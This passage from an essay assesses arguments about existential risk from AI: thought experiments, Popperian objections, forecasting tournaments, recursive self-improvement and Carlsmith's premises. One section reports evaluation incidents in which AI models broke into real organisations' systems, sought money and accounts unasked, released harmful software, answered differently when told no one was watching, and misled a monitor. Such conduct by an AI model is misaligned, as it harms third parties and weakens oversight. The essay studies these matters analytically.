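The word "possible" also changes meaning in these arguments. Alasdair Urquhart, a logician, complained that philosophers of mind were relying on far-fetched cases without asking what resources the imagined devices would need. He distinguished things that exist only in the mathematical sense from devices that someone could physically construct. For example, a program could pass for human in a typed conversation of 500 characters by looking up a stored reply for every possible conversation. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30<sup>500</sup>, or about 10<sup>738</sup>, sequences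 of that length. The observable universe holds only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody could build the program, even though it exists mathematically.

Nordmann took up this point in his 2007 paper and extended it to the difference between what the laws of nature allow and what human beings can make. *Against nanoethics* quotes him calling for scientists and engineers with the courage to draw that distinction in public. He said that, as a citizen, he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for everything that does not contradict a few laws of nature.

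*Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis and tries to close both gaps. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Some of these agents are purely theoretical, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, and Urquhart's objection applies fully to them. Others are physically possible. The paper then argues that if humans can build machines with human-level intelligence, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence humans could produce, directly or through other machines.

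This answers Nordmann about goals but not about intelligence, because the crucial step assumes the intelligence. Progress in AI has made that assumption much easier to accept than it was in 2012. But the conclusion is still about what developers could build. A developer who could give a machine almost any goal could presumably give it a decent one, if the developer knew how to specify that goal and check the result.

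### Hanson's demand for familiar tests

Hanson's objection in the 2008 debate applies even to stories about things that people can build. He argues in *Test Near, Apply Far* that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should first test them on subjects they know well. An astronomer who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the great voids in distant space should look for that matter nearby, or try to make some. For distant subjects, where mistakes are hard to detect, people should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar ones.

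Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have followed this advice before humans appeared, using only ideas tested in a world without human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The next day, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky added that a familiar test can prove less than it seems to, because several theories may fit the same history. Computer chips improved at a steady exponential rate over the years, but also at a steady rate relative to the time researchers spent thinking. Past data cannot distinguish these descriptions, which would give very different predictions if researchers began to think faster. Hanson replied that he was asking only for vetting, a lower standard than verification, and that people cannot trust an unvetted idea merely because it would be convenient.

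Yudkowsky's point shows that testing an assumption against familiar cases may not be enough, but the test is still worth doing. Instrumental convergence passes it fairly well, since people and companies with very different aims nearly all want money and try to survive. But Yudkowsky's warning also weakens this evidence for his own side. Living things have been through natural selection and companies through competition, so they may seek survival because those that didn't seek it have disappeared. Familiar cases cannot easily separate this explanation from Bostrom's, in which survival is useful for almost any goal. A machine without that history would be a better test. The assumption of one stable, overriding goal fits familiar cases less well, since the agents people know best have many goals and often change them.

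Hanson made a more practical argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said people should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form before trying to envision and deal with it, because resources saved now will be available later. He allowed for exceptions, and thought the dispute was mostly about whether AI is one.

### "Calamity Theory"

Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Calamity Theory*, approach Bostrom's method from literary studies and critical theory. In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, a summary for CAPAS, a research centre in Heidelberg, Schuster describes the method as a mixture of utilitarian maximisation, planning with probabilistic scenarios, and advocacy of transhumanism, which aims to overcome human limits through technology. Schuster and Woods argue that this mixture is inherently biased towards spectacular disasters with technological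 remedies and neglects the everyday work of living together.

They do not object to all speculation. Schuster credits Bostrom with important arguments about how to study any apocalyptic scenario, including hypothetical ones, and agrees that the risks Bostrom lists need urgent study. He objects to the scope of Bostrom's definitions. As he reads them, the loss of potential in the definition of existential risk would cover social movements that merely prevented a technological utopia, while past genocides count only as lesser catastrophes. The third chapter of *Calamity Theory* proposes starting instead from embodied lives and concrete suffering, such as that caused by colonialism, racism and economic oppression.

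This criticism of thought experiments is strongest on what they include and leave out. The author decides what goes into an imagined case, and the paperclip story has a machine, a goal and a universe of raw materials, but no regulators, rival firms or workers who might switch the machine off. Leaving them out is reasonable in a story that explains a mechanism, but a forecaster has to put them back, and may forget to if the story is vivid enough. However, Schuster and Woods do not show that either of Bostrom's theses is false. Requiring researchers to begin from concrete suffering would also make it hard for them to study a disaster that has never happened, and Schuster agrees that they should study such disasters.

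### Refuting a claim of safety

A proof of possibility is much more useful against someone who claims that a danger cannot arise. The claim that no sufficiently intelligent machine would harm people covers every such machine, so one counterexample refutes it. The person who offers the counterexample doesn't have to show that anyone will build that machine or estimate how likely that is.

People do make roughly this kind of claim. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everybody. If her reason is that intelligence by itself guarantees such concern, the orthogonality thesis is a direct reply, and she would have to defend something like the moral realism that Häggström considers. But if she means only that developers will probably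 succeed in giving the machine decent values, imagining a machine with terrible ones does not rebut her.

The same limit applies to practical safety claims. Suppose a company argues that its system is safe because the system's only goal is to complete the tasks it receives. The paperclip story shows that this reason is inadequate, since the imagined machine's only goal is also to complete its task. The company then needs a better reason, such as reliable obedience to an order to stop, or a barrier between the system and anything it could damage. But the story doesn't show that the company's system is dangerous, or how dangerous it might be.

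### What AI models have since done

Researchers no longer have to rely entirely on imagined machines. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its AI models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident from transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In all four incidents, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked to retrieve a piece of secret information. A mistake in the set-up had left the internet open, and the instructions never specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

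The company at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on those statements. The assessment identifies two problems: recklessness, or a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

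In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to obtain money and accounts it needed for later steps, then released harmful software that real systems installed. Researchers reran the model from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, although in most reruns it kept going. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

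These results bear most directly on instrumental convergence. Nobody had asked the model to get money or accounts, but it tried to because they would help with its task. This is the kind of evidence Hanson wanted, from a system that has not had to compete for survival as animals and companies have. But the test is far from clean, because the models had learned from human writing, which is full of people seeking money. The assigned task was also a break-in, so taking things without permission was not a large departure.

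The incidents also give some support to premise 3, that a system's goal can differ from what people wanted. The testers wanted the models to solve an exercise without hurting anyone, and the instructions left out the limits that a sensible person would have understood. The incidents also show that considerable skill does not guarantee restraint, which is a small part of the orthogonality thesis, but they cannot show its much broader claim that almost any goal is possible.

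The assessment offers little support for the rest of the forecast. It reports no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents, and no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence. The absence of other goals does not count against the paperclip story, because the machine in that story also has no goal beyond its assigned task. The absence of evasion and concealment counts for more, because a system that left its actions in plain view would be much easier to stop. A system determined to keep itself running would also be unlikely to try to quit, yet some models tried to abandon the exercise, and in the fourth incident the model broke in after it had been unable to abort its task.

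Even the reassuring findings call for caution. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has given METR, an outside evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation. It has also examined the fourth incident only preliminarily. Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its insistence that the environment was simulated also misled an automated monitor that the company tested on the transcript. Both behaviors are relevant to whether people would notice trouble in time, though neither amounts to deliberate concealment. The assessment also omits a separate incident involving the same model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that incident from its own tests, for which it had deliberately connected the model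 to the internet.

The four incidents also do not provide a rate for ordinary use. The models were running without their usual safeguards, on instructions to carry out a cyberattack, and the search looked for cases in which they had reached the internet. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, which would mean that developers have some influence over premises 3 and 4. But in tests that recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the researchers are unsure how these models would behave in real surroundings.

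## Whether conjectures about the far future can be tested

Anthropic could rerun its models because they exist, but most macrostrategic conjectures concern things that nobody can rerun, such as the next thousand years of history. Critics who follow the philosopher Karl Popper think this is a fatal defect. Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. He also argued that no science could foresee the course of history.

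### Popper's argument against prophecy

Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, turns Popper's argument about history against FHI. It comes from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), in which Popper attacked the belief, common among Marxists, that social scientists can discover where history is heading. It has three main steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
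2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Step 1 is hard to deny. Popper considered step 2 decisive, because people cannot know today what they will only learn tomorrow. Masrani illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the speaker describes the rim, hub and spokes, thereby inventing it.

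The story shows that nobody can describe a radically new idea before someone has had it. But people can often predict that a problem will be solved without knowing how. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) distinguishes progress that comes from steady work, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs new insight. Its example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. Anyone who had predicted in 2012 that a proof would come within 20 years would have been right without knowing how to prove it, but would have had little reason to say 20 years instead of 100. In the same way, people can describe a machine that outperforms them at every intellectual task without knowing how to build one. Step 2 is a good reason to distrust the dates they give for such a machine,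 but not to dismiss the possibility of one.

Popper himself limited step 3, ruling out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. He allowed social scientists to predict what would happen under stated conditions. Many macrostrategic claims are conditional in this way, but, as Nordmann complained, people usually draw unconditional advice from them.

Masrani calls it completely nonsensical to predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person at most mental work, will arrive within 50 years. But if nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can predict that AGI won't arrive, either, and governments still have to decide whether to prepare for AGI.

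Max Daniel, a researcher at FHI, replied to an earlier post by Masrani that predicting dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate in 2100 but is the same kind of problem, because both forecasts combine laws with trends. Masrani answers that climate science relies on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas longtermists rely on trends, which can stop. For example, a child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. He finds the same mistake in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the number of future lives, which multiply the number of centuries by the number of lives per century and range from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup>.

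Daniel seems to be right that the difference is one of degree. Climatologists can use physics to estimate how much warming a given quantity of greenhouse gas will cause, but the quantity in 2100 depends on policies and inventions that no scientific law determines. But Masrani is right that the difference is large, since nobody has a theory of how civilisations behave that is comparable to the physics of greenhouse gases. The estimates of future lives are also conditional, because multiplying numbers cannot show that a population will last.

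### Untestable in principle, or only in time

Popper's objection fits some macrostrategic claims much better than others. No observation could refute the conjecture that civilisation, unless it collapses, will eventually develop every useful technology that is possible. The conjecture sets no deadline, so if a technology is still missing in the year 3000, a defender can still say that it will come later.

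Chugg, in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, makes a similar complaint about adjustable numbers. Greaves and MacAskill assumed in a draft that 10<sup>15</sup> people are still to come, and supposed that a billion dollars could lower the risk of catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. On those figures, a gift of $10,000 does as much good as saving 100,000 lives. Chugg says that if a critic thinks 0.001% is far too high, a longtermist can restore the conclusion by assuming more future people. Greaves and MacAskill derived their population figure from a 1% chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for another billion years, so readers can dispute the 1%, but Chugg is right that no data will settle it soon.

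Other claims can be tested, but too late for the result to help anyone. Survivors in 2101 could refute a prediction that humanity will die out by 2100, but nobody would be left to confirm it. A probability is even harder to refute, because survival is compatible with both a 19% risk and a 1% risk.

Some conjectures have consequences that people can observe early, and Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for these even in philosophical arguments. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. They replace his conclusion with the weaker claim that programmers of advanced AI will have to deal with problems of self-reference. Experience can confirm or refute this claim, but it rules out fewer futures than Lucas's, and confirming it would not show that he was right.

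### What a scientific model of extinction would need

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine what it would take to study one of these conjectures rigorously. They call it the "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The conjecture is that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true.

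Since nobody should test this by experiment, they consider theoretical models, meaning simplified worlds in which researchers could work out what a powerful agent would do. They compare the problem to a dispute about a rocket. Alice says that her rocket will reach the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. They can assess Bob's objection without an accurate model of the whole flight, but a model in which the Moon stands still is useless to them. Kovarik and his colleagues apply the same reasoning to the usual argument for extinction and arrive at these conditions:

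- The designers must have tried to make the model a reasonably accurate picture of what they are studying. The rules of chess are a good model of chess but not of a medieval war.
- The things people care about must not be basic elements of the model. If the agent has one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying a goal.
- The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything, because the argument says that it will want its surroundings as resources.
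- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have at least one of four ways around restrictions: working through other agents, copying itself, tampering with the mechanism that restrains it, or exploiting effects that its designers did not know about.

A rigorous theoretical argument also requires a model that experts can solve, by finding a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and proving that it is nearly optimal. Each of the other conditions makes this harder. The real world meets every condition except solvability. Experiments could replace theory, but they might require ever more powerful AI, which may itself be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that existing scientific methods might be unable to assess extinction caused by AI, whether or not the risk is real.

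This suggestion depends on the assumption that any model meeting all the conditions will be too complex to solve, which the paper considers plausible but does not prove. The paper also allows that researchers could divide the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. Anthropic's reruns of its cybersecurity incidents have already tested one small part. The paper therefore gives good reason not to expect one decisive test, but many partial tests remain possible. Because the law concerns unlimited pursuit of a goal, even a proof of it would not show what a particular machine will do.

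### The record on AI dates

By 2012, FHI was studying the track record of people who forecast advanced AI. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. The dates were often 50 years apart, and 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Predicting AI in about 20 years is convenient for forecasters, because it makes their work relevant and delays any embarrassment until late in their careers. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which does not support another popular suspicion, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

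Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this was a mistake. The public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, counted as both experts and non-experts. They accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The corrected data still showed the clustering but no longer supported the claim that expertise made no difference.

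They also found the same clustering among 15 predictions that had already failed. That comparison is limited because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes nearly all the long-range ones. Predictions made around 2010 for the years up to 2035 may still come true.

Research on expertise gives a more general reason to expect poor forecasts. It suggests that people learn to judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of a machine unlike any before it gets almost no feedback.

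### Asking people about extinction

In July 2008, FHI surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. Respondents rated superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology the most likely causes, at 5% each, with nuclear war at 1% and a natural pandemic at 0.05%. Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the numbers skeptically. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also presumably more worried about them than most. Nanotechnology weapons ranked high at a time when books and journals about nanotechnology were multiplying, which suggests that the answers also reflected what people were then discussing.

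The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a much more careful exercise. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with money as an incentive. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or related subjects. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The organisers published the overall medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI figures in the last row compare AI specialists with superforecasters and come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two critics, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024).

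| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants changed their minds. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed as the risk of being proved wrong fell. In support of this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high others' long-run forecasts would be.

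The gap between the groups may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, estimated extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, most of whom had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities, but the organisers had not tested this.

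### Three years of results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

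| What happened in AI | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and this time the specialists were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Most of these trends continued over the two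 or three years, though Masrani is right that trends can stop.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to find out whose views of the long run deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Nobody can yet use short-run accuracy to choose between a person who puts the risk of extinction at 6% and one who puts it at 1%, since people of similar accuracy hold both views. This does not prove that short-run skill is useless over a century. The 38 questions were also not very informative, because many concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

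The AI results are more relevant. Superforecasters who thought AI was safe because it would progress slowly now have less reason to think it safe. But someone can expect rapid progress and still think that developers will keep AI under control, and none of these questions tested whether they will. Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers and the best-known researcher on forecasting skill, had earlier written that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030.

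### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing past frequencies, a reliable theory, or a personal record of good judgment. An insurer has data on thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from the many small asteroid impacts they have observed to large ones. Forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have no comparable past cases and no such theory. They have to rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI specialists put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller.

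Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record would not show that someone's estimates of very small risks can be trusted, because exaggerating them barely affects the score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome.

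This figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, as people in a tournament do, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand forecasts. If all the questions were about rare events, about a thousand might be enough. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated disasters expects about five of them, and if none occurs, that is evidence that the estimates were too high. But nobody can find hundreds of independent events that resemble extinction by AI, so the main obstacle to testing is the lack of comparable cases that Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

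Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone who discusses policy relies on some estimate, and that phrases such as "very unlikely" merely hide it. Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later for the forecasting site Metaculus, also argues that probabilities let people say in advance how they would react to new evidence. In Hickman's example, someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person might raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand.

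In fact, the estimate could rise at most a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, even if every route to extinction involved such an attack. The error supports Hickman's argument in one way, because nobody could have detected it if the person had only described moving from "very unlikely" to "more worried". It also shows how easily people produce probabilities without working out the implications.

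Hickman's evidence from practice is better. The Metaculus community's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Meanwhile, newspapers and magazines published confident, contradictory articles. This is a good defence of assigning probabilities to events that seem unique. But the forecasters had daily news and learned the outcome within months, which nobody forecasting extinction can do.

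One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the uncertainty applies equally to their own position. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself an estimate of the kind they distrust. They argue in defence that people who want to restrict others' freedom must carry the burden of proof, but this is a political principle, not a fact about forecasting. Another reader pointed out that an estimate of extinction already includes guesses about what people will do to prevent it. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no equivalent baseline, because developers try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. So even with a trustworthy figure of 3%, a minister would not know how much a particular law would reduce the risk.

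Both sides accept forecasts of nearer events, such as what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the economy. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, differed over how quickly new abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Evidence about how quickly abilities arrive will come well before the question of extinction is settled, which is one reason forecasts of nearer events might matter.

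### Recursive self-improvement

One conjecture about causes is already becoming observable. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. As Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion". Sandberg recalls that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI, especially self-improving AI, kept growing. It became *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

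rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Let *I* be the system's intelligence. Suppose that the system does most of the work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to *I*, and that recalcitrance is proportional to *I*<sup>β</sup>. Then

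d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*<sup>1−β</sup>,

where *c* is a constant. If β is zero, intelligence grows exponentially. If β is negative, so that improvements get easier, growth is faster than exponential and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which means that in reality something would have to stop it. If β is one, each step forward takes as long as the one before, and above one, progress slows down. The idea that AI can improve AI is therefore not enough for an explosion. A great deal depends on β, which nobody could measure in 2014.

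The philosophical paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) gives reasons for expecting growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step, such as running experiments, can hold back all the others. Physical limits and scarce resources eventually slow growth too, and exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, as in computer chess. In terms of the equation, these are mostly reasons to think that β is well above zero. The paper places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, but does not show that one is impossible.

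There is now evidence on at least part of the dispute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines full recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and states, "We are not there yet." It reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. However, code is an input to progress, and a company can write eight times as much of it without its models improving eight times as fast.

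Salvaggio summarises a November 2026 assessment by METR, which Anthropic commissioned, as finding that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in one year as they would previously have gained in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the rate of progress rose from one to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without its help would have been about 1.2.

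Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, considers this the early to middle stage of recursive self-improvement and thinks the figure understates the effect. AI helps with research but does not directly provide more chips or data, and researchers find the easiest ideas first. To double overall progress, AI must therefore have made the research work much more than twice as fast. This inference is reasonable, and the feedback that Good imagined appears to exist. But the inference also supports the sceptics, because it relies on the bottlenecks and diminishing returns that they predicted.

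Two laboratories have described their progress very differently. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. In October, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

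Anthropic's estimate and DeepMind's October report are compatible, because one can't read a speed-up directly from the share of work that AI does. If a project's steps must be done in order, and AI instantly finishes the steps that used to fill 26% of the time, the project still takes 74% as long as before, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. AI can also speed up work that people lead, which the 26% leaves out. DeepMind's two statements are harder to reconcile. The recent gains may have come after the period the October report covered, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using "recursive self-improvement" to mean any help that AI gives its developers. Both companies also have commercial reasons to choose their words carefully.

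To estimate β, researchers would need to observe several equal steps in capability and see whether the time between them shrinks or grows, after allowing for changes in staff and computing power. One doubling of the pace is consistent with both an explosion and a single burst of progress that soon levels off. The conjecture is testable in a way that Bostrom's claims about distant galaxies are not, and the answer may come while people can still act on it. But the companies hold most of the data, and Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

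## Arguments with many steps

The argument that AI will lead to catastrophe has several steps, and even a good measurement of how fast AI improves itself would settle only one of them. Critics object that people who find each step of a long argument convincing can easily become far too confident in its conclusion.

Suppose that an argument has ten steps, each 90% likely to be true, and that the steps are independent, so that learning whether one is true gives no clue about the others. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. To be 90% sure of all ten, a person would have to be about 99% sure of each. If the steps are not independent but each is still 90% likely, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from zero, if exactly one step is always false, to 90%, if the steps are either all true or all false.

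### Why a detailed story seems likely

People often find a story more believable as it gains detail. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would also break off. The forecasters asked about both events gave higher probabilities, which cannot be right, because the break happens whenever both events happen. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, so the longer story is easier to picture, even though more has to happen for it to come true.

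*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Van Gelder 2016) discusses a related mistake, in which people allegedly fail to multiply the probabilities along a chain of independent events. Readers can easily make both errors when they read an account of an AI takeover. Each detail about how the machine copies itself, earns money and hires helpers makes the takeover easier to imagine, but that particular version less probable.

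### Carlsmith's six premises

Most macrostrategists do not state the probabilities of their steps, but Joseph Carlsmith gave one for every step of his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The table gives his premises about such systems for the period up to 2070.

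| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
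| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith can multiply these figures without assuming that the premises are independent, because each one is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. The probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. So the 40% for premise 5 is his estimate of the chance that AI will disempower humanity in a world where AI systems have already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, not his overall estimate.

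He doubts premises 3 and 5 most. On premise 3, he expects that building a system that would never seek power in any situation would be very difficult. He is much less sure how difficult it is to build one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, since training against visible power-seeking might help a lot and tests would reveal many problems. On premise 5, he thinks the world would be in a dire position after a trillion dollars of damage, but might still get the systems under control.

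Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value is enough to double their product. Raising them by a fifth, so that 65% becomes 78% and 40% becomes 48%, gives a total of 13%, and lowering them by a fifth gives 1.7%. Two people who disagree only slightly about each premise, but always in the same direction, can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of more than seven. If their disagreements went in different directions, some would cancel out. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

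His figures for premises 1 and 2 now look low, because AI agents have improved since 2021 and companies have commercial reasons to keep improving them. But even if both premises were certain, his other figures would put the total risk at just under 10%. Anyone who now puts it much higher must either be more pessimistic than he is about whether developers can control these systems or correct their failures, or expect catastrophe by another route.

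### The multiple-stage fallacy

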